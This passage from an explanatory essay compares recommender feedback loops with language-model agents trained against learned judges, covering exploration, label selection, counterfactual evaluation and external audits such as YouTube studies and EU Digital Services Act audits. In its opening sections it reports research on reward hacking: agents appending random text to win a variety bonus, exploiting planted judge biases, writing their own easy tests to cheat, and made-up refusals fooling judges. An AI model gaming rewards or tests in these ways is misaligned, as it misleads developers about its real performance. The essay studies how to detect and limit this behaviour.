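Agents can also exploit a variety bonus directly. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), an agent rewarded for correct maths answers and for variety learned to give the right answer and then write random text. When the researchers tried to reward only variety related to the question, the agent switched to random text that was superficially related. This didn't happen when a reward model read the whole response. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) limits the problem by capping the bonus and giving it only for correct solutions. A developer who can't check correctness, though, could only give the bonus for solutions that the judge accepts, including those it accepts by mistake.

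An agent may learn nothing from trying varied things, even when the variety is genuine. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a toy example in which a learner doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. One action reveals the answer because it always leads to one state in the first world and to a different state in the second. The other action leads to either state at random. A learner rewarded for the variety of states it visits picks the random action and never finds out which world it is in.

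### More variety exposes more of the judge's errors

Variety helps an agent find answers that its judge overrates. The seeding experiment by Lyu and colleagues provides the most direct evidence, because they varied how often the agent wrote each kind of near-empty answer. Across their main runs with four judges, none of 112 combinations of run and answer type led to exploitation when that type made up 0.3% of the earlier training examples. At 1.2%, two of 112 did, and at 4%, seven did. The trend just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). A bonus for rare answers differs from seeding, but it also raises the share of flawed answers that the agent writes.

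Planted biases show a similar pattern. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* added 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the agent came to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. It never did in the other two, where the rewarded features were blessings and a particular format. The researchers suspect that the agent too rarely wrote answers with those features.

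Sampling more can have the same effect without any bonus. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) analysed 325 training runs in which a coding agent could cheat its tests, for example by writing its own easy ones. Increasing the number of attempts per problem, within a range of 16 to 64, could make cheating take over sooner. More attempts give a rare trick more chances to earn a reward. The tests were programs, but the same reasoning applies to a language-model judge.

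If the judge's score goes straight into training, an agent that finds one of the judge's errors early will also start exploiting it early. A developer could instead let a copy of the agent explore before training and have people check its unusual high-scoring answers. Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% of a run's output, to identify every type that could take over. But they had a list of 14 types to look for, and developers usually have no such list.

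Blocking the errors one at a time achieves little. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs and automatically rejected the type of error that had taken over, another type replaced it, only 10 and 20 steps later than the first had appeared. A judge needs corrections that cover more than the latest type of error, and these have to come from labels.

### Choosing what people should label

Labels are expensive, so developers have to choose which answers to have labelled. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that labelling whatever the agent happens to write is unlikely to turn up novel answers. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) used Thompson sampling to choose pairs of answers for people to compare, and needed far fewer comparisons to reach high performance.

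*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The reward model has 100 small prediction heads on top of a shared language model. The agent writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the program requests a label for the pair on which the heads disagree most about which answer is better. If every head gives the first answer a 50% chance of being better, the two answers are probably equivalent, and a label would be close to random. But if half of the heads predict 10% and the other half 90%, a label will show which half is wrong. In one example about the sentiment of a sentence, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

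With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched a standard one that used 200,000. Some of the saving came from labelling the current agent's answers rather than from choosing pairs well. A version that labelled those answers in random pairs also did much better than the standard method, which labelled only the original agent's answers. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but that figure is an extrapolation. Another language model both simulated the human choices and measured the final performance, so the study shows how to learn a labeller's standard from fewer labels but not how to correct that standard if it is wrong.

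Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from selecting informative pairs for judges to compare. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons by several judges, choosing the pairs either at random or with a rule meant to find informative ones. The rule gave no consistent advantage in win rate and took about 20 times as long per cycle. It helped mainly when training was fragile. With one judge, a small Gemma model lost 9.6 percentage points on average on general benchmarks when trained on random pairs, but nothing when trained on selected ones. The loss with random pairs varied greatly between runs.

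The two studies' results may differ because the studies used different selection rules. Oh and colleagues' rule first picked prompts on which the agent was unsure, then pairs of answers that the agent already separated by a wide margin. It didn't look for disagreement about which answer was better. They also trained the agent directly on the labels, with no reward model in between, so the experiment didn't test whether selection improves a judge.

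*When Self-Belief Misleads* shows that the treatment of unlabelled answers matters too. An agent trained on its own majority votes, and the researchers bought correct answers for 20% of the problems. These are average scores on six maths benchmarks for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters:

| Correct answers bought for | Other problems | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Majority vote | 36.5 |
| A random 20% | Majority vote | 35.5 |
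| The 20% with the most divided votes | Majority vote | 36.9 |
| The 20% where votes misled most, chosen with hindsight | Majority vote | 39.5 |
| 20% chosen by a trained predictor | Majority vote if it seemed reliable, otherwise dropped | 43.6 |
| All | – | 44.6 |

Labeling problems at random, or those where the votes were most divided, barely helped, because wrong votes on the other problems still misled the agent. Choosing the most divided votes also misses problems where a large majority agrees on a wrong answer. Even choosing problems with hindsight added only three points when the remaining wrong votes were kept. The trained predictor added seven, so much of its advantage probably came from dropping votes it rated as unreliable.

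The study also measures a label's value as the distance between the advantages computed with and without it. Suppose five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer. Under majority vote, each of those five has an advantage of +0.77 and each of the other three has −1.29. If the other three are right, scoring against the correct answer reverses every sign, and the distance is 5.7. If they are also wrong, every advantage becomes zero, and the distance is only 2.8. A label is therefore more valuable while the agent still sometimes writes the right answer. Output variety and fresh labelling support each other here, because a label can reinforce a right answer only if the agent's attempts are varied enough to include one.

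Selection by uncertainty can miss errors, and variety alone doesn't fix this. Asghari and colleagues' 100 heads share most of their network and learn from the same labels. If they all overrate made-up refusals, they won't disagree about them, so the program won't request labels for them. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes an opposite use of uncertainty, steering the agent away from answers that the reward model is unsure about. This makes exploitation harder, but the judge then never learns about those answers, just as the greedy recommender never learned about video B. Reserving some labels for randomly chosen answers, and some for the highest-scoring ones, would cover errors that the judge makes with confidence.

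### What corresponds to a growing catalogue

In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, exploration stopped degeneracy only when the catalogue also kept growing. A judged agent already has an endless supply of possible answers, so to avoid degeneracy it must combine exploration with new prompts, new tasks or new sources of judgement.

New prompts make it harder for the agent to rely on a few memorised answers, but they don't help against a trick that works on any prompt, such as a near-empty answer. Adding harder problems to challenge an improving agent may also create the conditions for exploitation, which Lyu and colleagues saw only on hard problems. Deng and colleagues found that training on easy problems first led to earlier cheating than many other orders did. Orders chosen with their simulator delayed cheating by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orders of the same problems.

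The choice of tasks affects which of a judge's errors an agent can find. The agent didn't exploit the judge's planted preference for a particular format in medical answers, but it found the preference at step 301 in a set of instruction-following tasks. A wider range of tasks could therefore reveal more of a judge's errors, though it wouldn't correct them.

New sources of judgement are the closest match. A new video helps a recommender because users' reactions to it don't depend on the system's predictions. For a judge, the equivalent is an opinion whose errors are independent of the judge's own. Adding more language models may not provide that independence, since Rentschler and Roberts' agent learned to satisfy most of a panel of four. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats labelling as a choice of whom to ask as well as what to ask about, which would let developers bring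 in people with different expertise as the agent's answers change.

If the comparison holds, a single batch of labels at the start is like a catalogue that never grows, so new labels should be added throughout training. The number needn't be large. One of Lyu and colleagues' runs had 256 answers at each of 300 steps, so labelling 1% of them would take 768 labels. A similar share was nearly enough to stabilise Rentschler and Roberts' self-judging model, though a judge that scores from 0 to 9 might need many more.

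## Counterfactual evaluation from logged data

Exploration produces a log of outputs that a system chose partly at random. Engineers can use this log to estimate how a different policy would have performed over the same period, which is called counterfactual or off-policy evaluation. The usual alternative is a live experiment. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) point out that each live experiment requires fully implementing the change and typically takes a couple of months, while engineers can use one log to answer many questions.

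### Reweighting the log

Suppose a recommender showed video A with probability 90% and video B with probability 10%. Its log contains 1,000 displays, and an engineer wants to know how a policy that shows each video half the time would have done.

| Video | Displays | Clicks | Old probability | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 270 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| B | 100 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

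The average in the log is 320 clicks per 1,000 displays, or 0.32. The new policy would have shown B five times as often, so each display of B should count five times, and each display of A should count a little over half. In general, let $x_i$ be the situation in record $i$ (the user, for example), $a_i$ the item shown and $r_i$ the response, with 1 for a click and 0 for none. If $\pi_0$ is the old policy and $\pi'$ the new one, the estimate is

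$$\hat V(\pi') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi'(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i = \frac{270\times 0.56+50\times 5}{1000} = 0.40$$

The denominator $\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)$ is the propensity, the probability with which the old policy chose that output, so this is called the inverse-propensity estimator.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few records count for a lot. Statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of record $i$. Here it is 360, so the estimate from the 1,000 displays is about as precise as one from 360 displays under the new policy. For a policy that always shows B, the effective sample size would be only 100.

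The estimate is right on average only if the recorded propensities are correct. If the log gave B's probability as 0.2 and A's as 0.8, the same clicks would produce an estimate of 0.29, and the better policy would look worse than the old one. Correct weights average about 1, so the average of 0.81 here is a warning sign. Self-normalising, which means dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, raises the estimate to 0.36.

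The old policy must also have had some chance of choosing every output that the new one would choose. If the old policy had always shown A and received 300 clicks, the log would contain no information about B. The formula would give 0.15, as if nobody would ever click B, and self-normalising would give 0.30, as if B were as popular as A.

Finally, the responses must not depend on which policy is running. If users tired of B when they saw it five times as often, and its click rate fell to 30%, the new policy would really earn 0.30. This drop wouldn't appear in the log, which was recorded when B was rare.

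### Advertisements, songs and coats

Bottou and colleagues use an example from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to show why logs without deliberate randomness mislead. The second advertisement on a page received clicks on 7.5% of pages where the top one had a high predicted click rate, and on 6.2% of the others. But when they divided the pages by the second advertisement's own predicted click rate, it received clicks less often below a top advertisement with a high predicted click rate in both groups. The likely reason is that people who are about to buy something click more on every advertisement, which raises both the top advertisement's predicted click rate and the clicks on the second.

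To remove such hidden causes, they randomised the minimum score that an advertisement needed to appear above the search results. On each page, the system multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7. They used data from 22 million pages, collected over five weeks, to estimate advertisements, clicks and revenue per page under other settings. When they estimated the effect of lowering the minimum by 18%, the results closely matched measurements from a separate slice of traffic that used the lower minimum. The randomness slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

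The match is good evidence for the method, but not for using it over the long term. Bottou and colleagues asked what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", so they assigned each page view to a slice separately, regardless of who the user was. A user who gradually learned to ignore bad advertisements could have seen pages from every slice, so the check would have missed this learning too.

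Computing the weights from the probability of each page, rather than the probability of the exact scores behind it, made estimates from the same log reliable over a wider range of settings. Users see only the finished page, and many different scores lead to the same page. If a page had a 22% chance of appearing under the old policy and a 34% chance under the new one, its weight can be 34/22, or about 1.5, whatever the exact scores were.

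Users often do part of the selection in ratings data, because they mostly rate what they expect to like. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of this in *Recommendations as Treatments*. They took a complete table of film ratings and revealed 5% of it, making high ratings much more likely to appear. They then used the revealed ratings to evaluate two flawed sets of predictions. One set wrongly predicted five stars for some one-star ratings, and the other did so for the same number of four-star ratings.

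| Flaw in the predictions | True average error | Unweighted estimate | Inverse-propensity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star predicted as five | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Four stars predicted as five | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The unweighted estimates put the two sets in the wrong order because one-star ratings, where the larger mistakes were, seldom appeared in the data.

Schnabel and colleagues knew the propensities in that test because they had set them. On real data, they had to estimate the propensities before training a recommender on the reweighted ratings. They then tested it on people's ratings of randomly chosen items. The average squared error fell from 1.891 to 0.989 for songs on Yahoo, and from 1.202 to 1.093 for coats in a simulated shop. For the songs, they had used a small random sample of ratings to help estimate the propensities, which may partly explain the larger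 gain. In their simulations, evaluations that used even poor estimates of the propensities were never worse than unweighted ones. But the survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) still describes estimating propensities for complicated kinds of selection as an open problem.

### A correction for repeated retraining

In a feedback loop, each recommendation depends on everything the system has learned from earlier ones. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) shows how to correct for this by weighting each rating by the inverse of the probability that the system would recommend that item, given the preferences it had inferred just beforehand. The system can calculate this probability itself. The correction doesn't require the whole history because past ratings influence the next recommendation only through the inferred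 preferences.

Many recommenders never show a user the same item twice, so once an item has appeared, the probability of showing it to that user again is zero. The method then uses the rating from the earlier step. This requires every user-item pair to have had some chance of occurring at some step. The method also assumes that recommending one item doesn't affect ratings of other items at the same step, and that a user would respond to an item the same way at any time.

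In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction lowered the average squared error from 2.001 to 1.818, compared with 1.896 for the best earlier method. But the simulation's conditions favoured the correction. At each step after the first, any item in a user's top 100 was only ten times as likely to appear as any other item, so nearly half of the recommendations came from outside the top 100. Few commercial recommenders explore that much, and with less exploration the weights would vary far more.

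The correction made users' recommendations overlap less in a simulation based on MovieLens ratings but more in a version of Chaney's simulation. In the latter, training the recommender on randomly chosen items, which removes the feedback loop altogether, also increased overlap. Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback can sometimes reduce similarity between users, so a developer can't assume that breaking the loop will also make recommendations more varied.

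The correction addresses selective feedback, but it assumes that users' responses stay constant, which rules out the recommender influencing them. Krauth and colleagues suggest adding time to the model for users whose tastes change. That would handle a taste for Christmas films in December, but not a taste that grows because the recommender keeps showing films that match it. In Jiang's model, even if the weights were exactly right, the ratings would still come from a user whom the recommender had changed.

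In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) try to separate people's own preferences from the recommender's influence using a single table of ratings and no propensities. They write that this is impossible without strong assumptions. Their assumptions limit the recommender's influence so that it can't dominate the ratings, which rules out a degenerate loop.

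### When the output is a whole answer

Language models provide the propensities this method needs, because they assign a probability to every token they write and the propensity of an answer is the product of these probabilities. The answer's weight is the product of the ratios between the new and old policies' token probabilities, so small differences compound. If the new policy makes each token of a 500-token answer 2% more likely, the weight is $1.02^{500}$, or about 20,000, and if it makes each token 2% less likely, the weight is about 1/24,000. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *VESPO* that the variance of these weights grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

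The problem comes up in ordinary training because developers often generate a large batch of answers and update the agent several times before generating another, so the agent learns from answers that a slightly older version wrote. The recorded probabilities can also be wrong. *PipelineRL* (2025) attributes differences between the two policies partly to rounding and to using separate software to write answers and to train. In *Advantage Matching* (2026), the average weight of whole answers differed from 1, which the paper attributes to a mismatch between the policies. A mismatch alone wouldn't cause this in a large enough sample, so either the recorded probabilities were wrong or the sample missed some rare answers with very large weights.

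Training methods deal with extreme weights by changing them. The table shows what several methods do with the 500-token answer, assuming it scored better than the rest of its group.

| Treatment | Weight | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | 20,000 | One answer can dominate the update |
| A separate, limited weight for each token | 1.02 per token | Ignores how the differences combine |
| Average ratio for the whole answer | 1.02 | A 50-token answer gets the same weight, though its exact weight is 2.7 |
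| Smooth suppression of extreme weights (*VESPO*) | Almost 0 | The answer has almost no effect |

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced the average ratio, arguing that a reward for a whole answer requires a correction to the whole answer. Every treatment that changes the weight adds some bias in exchange for lower variance, a tradeoff that *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes for such limits in general.

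This exchange can work well in training. Shen and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on maths problems, using each batch of answers for eight updates. Average accuracy on four benchmarks reached 70.0% with their method and 59.1% with the best of three other methods. On two smaller models, the gain was at most 1.5 points. Their method also remained stable when each batch was used for 64 updates.

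These results don't apply to evaluation, which has to produce an accurate estimate. An update only has to move the agent in a useful direction, and the next batch can correct mistakes. Suppressing the answers that a new policy favours most would bias the estimate towards the old policy.

Landesberg and Narayan found this kind of evaluation unreliable even when the weights looked reasonable. As a check, they included a copy of the old model with the same prompt. Every weight should have been 1, but the effective sample size was 26% of the full sample, so the probabilities themselves were unreliable. For the three models that differed from the old one, it was below 1%, equivalent to 20 to 35 of the 4,961 answers. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the rankings remained no better than chance. Only 19% to 49% of the old model's answers were of a kind the new models typically write,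 and adjusting the weights cannot supply answers that the old model never wrote.

Developers of language-model agents, however, often don't need to reweight old answers. They can have a new agent answer last month's prompts and pass the answers to the judge, whereas a recommender platform can't show a new feed to last month's users. Trustworthy verdicts on the new answers are still scarce.

### Reweighting leaves wrong verdicts in place

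Inverse-propensity estimation corrects for which outputs the system happened to produce. It does not correct for errors in the recorded response to each output. This is reasonable when the aim is to predict clicks, because the log records the clicks themselves, but a judge's approval is only an estimate of whether an answer is good.

The 1,000 records from the first example could instead be answers of two kinds, A and B, with the judge's approvals in place of clicks. In this case, the judge is right about every A, but all 50 of its approvals of B are mistakes.

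| Policy | Approved by the judge | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Old: 90% A, 10% B | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| New: 50% A, 50% B | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The estimate of 0.40 is a good prediction of how often the judge would approve the new policy's answers. But a developer who relied on it would adopt a policy that gives correct answers little more than half as often as the old one. Reweighting increased the judge's error from 0.05 to 0.25 because each wrong approval counts five times. The propensities are correct, both kinds of answer appear in the log, and the judge hasn't changed, so all the conditions of the method hold. A larger log would make the estimate of the approval rate more precise, but it wouldn't remove the judge's error.

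Training makes this pattern likely because answers that the judge overrates may be rare in the old log but common under the new policy, which gives them large weights.

Confidence intervals can fail to reveal such errors. When Landesberg and Narayan calculated 95% intervals from raw judge scores, the intervals contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. Calibrating the judge against trusted labels for the old model's answers fixed this for most of the new models. But one model had instructions to be unhelpful, and the calibrated judge overrated its answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trusted labels for that model's own answers revealed the error.

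Old labels can still help if developers apply the reweighting to the judge's errors instead of its scores. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) do this in *OTROPE*. The judge first scores the new model's answers. The method then adds a correction based on old answers that people have labelled:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} J(\tilde y_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(h_i - J(y_i)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the judge's score, $\tilde y_j$ is one of $N$ new answers, and $h_i$ is the human label for old answer $y_i$. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for old answers closer in meaning to the new ones, so the method doesn't need token probabilities. This resembles how Bottou and colleagues reweighted by the page rather than by the scores, because many different texts can make the same point.

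Suppose the judge scores short answers correctly but overrates long ones by 0.2, and its average score for the new model is 0.70. Suppose also that 20% of the old answers and 80% of the new ones are long. The unweighted correction is −0.04, which gives an estimate of 0.66. Weighting the old answers by their similarity to the new ones changes the correction to −0.16 and the estimate to 0.54.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. They estimated how often people preferred GPT-4 to other models, using labels collected for different models and a group of small judges that voted on each comparison. The average error was 0.414 when they reweighted the human labels alone, 0.124 with an unweighted correction and 0.029 with their own method. A much larger judge without correction had an error of 0.153. They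 had no access to token probabilities, so the 0.414 figure depends on approximate propensities. Their method's lead depended on how they measured similarity. With simple word counts, another method that combined judge scores with estimated propensities did slightly better on the same task, with an error of 0.105 against 0.114 for theirs.

The correction assumes that the judge makes similar errors on answers with similar meanings. This is plausible for a general preference for length, but not for the convincing wrong solutions in Wang's study. A solution that adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 is almost identical to one that gets 41, yet the judge is wrong about only one of them. If an agent discovers a trick that no labelled answer contains, the correction has no measured error to transfer. The models in these tests had not trained against the judges, so the results don't show how well the method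 works on an agent that has.

### Repeating the run with a trusted reward

Developers can find out how a judge affected an agent by training a second copy from the same starting point, with the same problems and settings, but replacing the judge's scores with checked answers. Wang ran such a control, and the small agent's accuracy barely changed, while agents with weak judges collapsed. Krauth and colleagues similarly define the effect of feedback in a recommender as the difference between a system trained on responses to its own recommendations and one trained on responses to random items. Auditors of recommenders on real platforms have built comparable pairs from automated accounts.

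A matched run needs no propensities, and it captures every effect of changing the reward, including answers the original agent would never have written. It can show that the judge caused a decline that might otherwise look like a fault in the training recipe. Training results also vary by chance, so a convincing comparison needs several runs of each kind. The rewards should also have the same form. A checked answer usually earns 0 or 1, while a judge may give partial credit, and on hard problems that difference alone can change how much the agent learns.

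The main limitation is that developers use judges mostly where they have no trusted reward. They can run the comparison on maths and hope that the result applies to essays, but a judge may have different weaknesses on essays. They could also pay experts to score a small run, which would show large effects but miss subtle ones. The comparison also measures the judge's total effect without identifying which verdicts were wrong.

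The same design can be used to compare a frozen judge with a retrained one. If an evaluator not used in either training run compares the two agents, a difference between them would be due to the updates to the judge, including their effect on what the agent learned to write.

### Rescoring answers with an earlier judge

An adaptive judge's scores are also hard to compare across rounds, because they come from different versions of the judge. If the average score rises, the agent may have improved by the judge's standard, or the standard may have changed. Developers can separate the two effects if they save the agent's answers and a copy of each version of the judge.

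Bottou and colleagues explain why this is possible when they distinguish replaying data from reweighting it. Replaying means running old inputs through a changed system, and it works only if one knows every step between the change and the measurement. Nobody can do this with a user, whose earlier state is gone, so recommenders have to rely on reweighting. But a frozen judge can score any answer again. Suppose it produces these average scores out of 9:

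| | Original judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent's answers | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Latest agent's answers | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The training records would show a rise from 5.0 to 7.5, but by the original standard the agent improved by only 0.5. Another 1.0 comes from the retrained judge giving every agent higher scores, much as the self-judging Llama model came to score more leniently. The remaining 1.0 is the additional increase the retrained judge gives to the latest agent's writing.

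That last figure is the one to investigate, though it may be harmless. The judge may have learned to reward the agent's exploits, or it may have learned to recognise good answers of a kind it hadn't seen before. The original judge can't show which happened, because freezing it also preserved its errors. If retraining had taught the judge to reject near-empty answers, for instance, the original would wrongly give those answers higher scores. Agreement between the two versions doesn't prove the scores are right either, because both may accept the same convincing mistakes.

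Rescoring also keeps the answers fixed. It can show how the original judge would have scored what the agent wrote, but only a matched run can show what the agent would have written if that judge had stayed in place.

The method requires few resources, though, and works for essays as well as for maths. Developers need to have saved the judge's weights, instructions, scoring criteria and settings, which may be impossible if another company hosts the judge and can change it without notice. The method may be most useful for choosing which answers to label. Retraining changed the standard for the answers on which the two versions disagree most, and a few human labels on those answers would show whether it changed for the better. Developers would still need to label a random sample of the remaining answers to find mistakes that both versions make.

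## External audits of recommenders and of judges

People who label a judge's answers can find mistakes that every version of the judge makes, because these people didn't learn from any version. External audits need the same kind of independence. An audit of a recommender or a judged agent is external if nobody uses its results to train or select the system, its measure doesn't share the evaluator's errors, and the system's developer doesn't control the audit.

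An audit can be misleading if its results feed back into training or if it shares the evaluator's errors. Developer control causes a different problem, since a developer can keep an accurate result private or hire an auditor who won't look closely. Several common checks meet only part of the definition:

| Check | Results stay out of the loop | Errors differ from the evaluator's | Outside the developer's control |
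|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' automated accounts on a video platform | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A developer's secret answer key | Yes | Yes | No |
| A second language model that rescores answers | Yes | Not reliably | Depends on who runs it |
| A frozen copy of the original judge | Yes | No | No |
| Correct answers that also train the judge | No | Yes | No |
| An accounting firm that the platform hires | Yes | Depends on its evidence | Only partly |

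A second model is an inexpensive check on a judge, but two models can share an error, as when made-up refusals fooled both a reference judge and GPT-4.1. Correct answers can stabilise a judge during training, but good results on those problems are then no longer independent evidence, so a developer would need to set other problems aside for the audit.

Recommender audits can also share the evaluator's errors. If auditors rated a video feed by watch time, they would repeat the assumption built into the feed that people value whatever holds their attention.

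### Automated viewers on YouTube

Researchers outside YouTube can't inspect its recommender, so they give it viewing behaviour and record what it recommends. They often use sock puppets, which are automated browsers that imitate users. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) used 100,000 of them. Each watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, then recorded its homepage. It also started from a new video and followed the "up next" recommendation up to 20 times.

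To place a video politically, Haroon and colleagues looked at the Twitter users who had shared it and counted how many well-known liberal accounts ($L$) and conservative accounts ($C$) they followed:

$$\text{slant} = \frac{C-L}{C+L}$$

If those users followed 30 liberal and 90 conservative accounts in total, the video's slant would be +0.5. The homepages reflected what each sock puppet had watched:

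| Category watched | Slant of the videos watched | Median slant of the homepage |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 to −0.6 | −0.25 |
| Centre-left | −0.6 to −0.2 | −0.14 |
| Centre | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.04 |
| Centre-right | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Right | 0.6 to 1 | 0.29 |

Following recommendations strengthened the effect. The starting videos came equally from all five categories, so 20% were on the right. After 20 recommendations, the share for right-wing sock puppets was about 27%, or 1.37 times as high. The right-wing videos they saw also became slightly more extreme, with the average slant rising from 0.78 to 0.83. Left-wing sock puppets showed a similar pattern, but the three groups nearer the centre didn't move towards more extreme videos. Haroon and colleagues concluded that YouTube directs users, especially right-leaning ones, to increasingly radical content.

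The same numbers also support a milder interpretation. In every group except the centre, the median homepage slant was closer to zero than the slant of any video the group had watched in training. A right-wing sock puppet that had watched only right-wing videos then received mostly videos from other categories. Whether this counts as radicalisation depends on what a real person with the same history would have watched next, which sock puppets cannot show because they have no preferences.

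### What the viewer would have watched anyway

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took 125 viewing histories, which they called focal users, from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Thirty-two of the histories were centrist, and 93 included substantial far-right viewing, which was rare in the full set of records.

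For each focal user, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about each of them. Then one bot watched the next 60 videos that the user had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar, and one chose a random video from the homepage. The researchers repeated this two or three times for most users, because YouTube doesn't give identical accounts identical recommendations.

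On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the real person. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the user's history. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos was 0.08. Twenty such videos would widen it by roughly half to three-quarters of a standard deviation.

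Without the bot that copied the person, the researchers would have seen far-right users receive partisan recommendations and might have blamed YouTube. The comparison shows that those users' own viewing was even more partisan. The two studies are compatible on whether recommendations reflect a user's politics, but they differ on whether the recommender makes viewing more partisan than it would otherwise be.

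The missing comparison may not account for the whole difference, though. Haroon's sock puppets weren't logged in and watched short stretches of videos from a single category, while Hosseinmardi's bots copied real and more varied histories. Haroon's study also scored videos individually, while Hosseinmardi's scored them by channel. Hosseinmardi's bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues couldn't rule out that this affected the recommendations. Their results also don't apply to YouTube before it changed its recommender in 2019.

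As in the feed experiments, past recommendations may have influenced what people chose for themselves. Some of the videos in their histories were probably recommended, so the experiment compares relying entirely on recommendations with a person's usual mix of recommendations, searches and links. It can't show what the person would have watched if the recommender had never existed.

Bots also have no opinions that could change, so in Jiang's terms they can detect a filter bubble but not an echo chamber. They do measure well how a recommender responds to a change in viewing. In a second experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After about 30 of these videos, the sidebar had almost stopped recommending far-right content, but the homepage still recommended a little of it after 90. A real user might still be interested in far-right content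 after the recommendations had faded.

Audits can test remedies too. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had bots watch 40 videos on one topic and then try to remove it from their recommendations. The topic never filled more than half of the homepage. Clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted homepage recommendations on average, but no method significantly reduced the ones shown beside a video. In a survey of 300 American users, 44% didn't know the button existed.

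### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some audits compulsory. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. As Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*, these services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks from their algorithms, and pay for an independent audit. They must also give researchers access to data, explain their algorithms to regulators and offer a recommender that doesn't use profiling. The European Commission can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

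In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports one explanation, that ChatGPT now includes search and the law has no separate category for AI services. The duties that Peers lists concern the service and its risks, and none specifically requires anyone to check a judge used in training.

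Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the first audit reports under the Act on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Unlike the YouTube experiments, these audits used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching someone carry out a procedure. These methods can establish that a control exists and worked on the day of the check, but a recommender that keeps learning may behave differently a month later.

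A platform's description of its own system can also mislead an auditor. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok provides explanations would have missed that these were false. Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with simulated users.

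### What audits and enforcement had produced by late 2026

In 2024, 19 services published their first audits. Nearly all the reports contained some negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. But Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that only X received a negative opinion on the central duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risks, and left it to the platform to decide what a good assessment was. The Knight-Georgetown Institute criticized the audits of recommenders for lacking common standards, which made their value depend on which firm did the work.

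The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on some of the systemic-risk duties because the Commission was already investigating. Their industry group had recommended this, reasoning that the Commission might hold evidence the auditors hadn't seen. Albert argues that the auditors withdrew where another check was most useful.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry group's advice. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender, moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. The law allows platforms to change auditors, and rotation can protect auditors' independence, but a platform that can replace a critical auditor has some control over the result. The accounting firm in the first table therefore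 only partly meets the definition.

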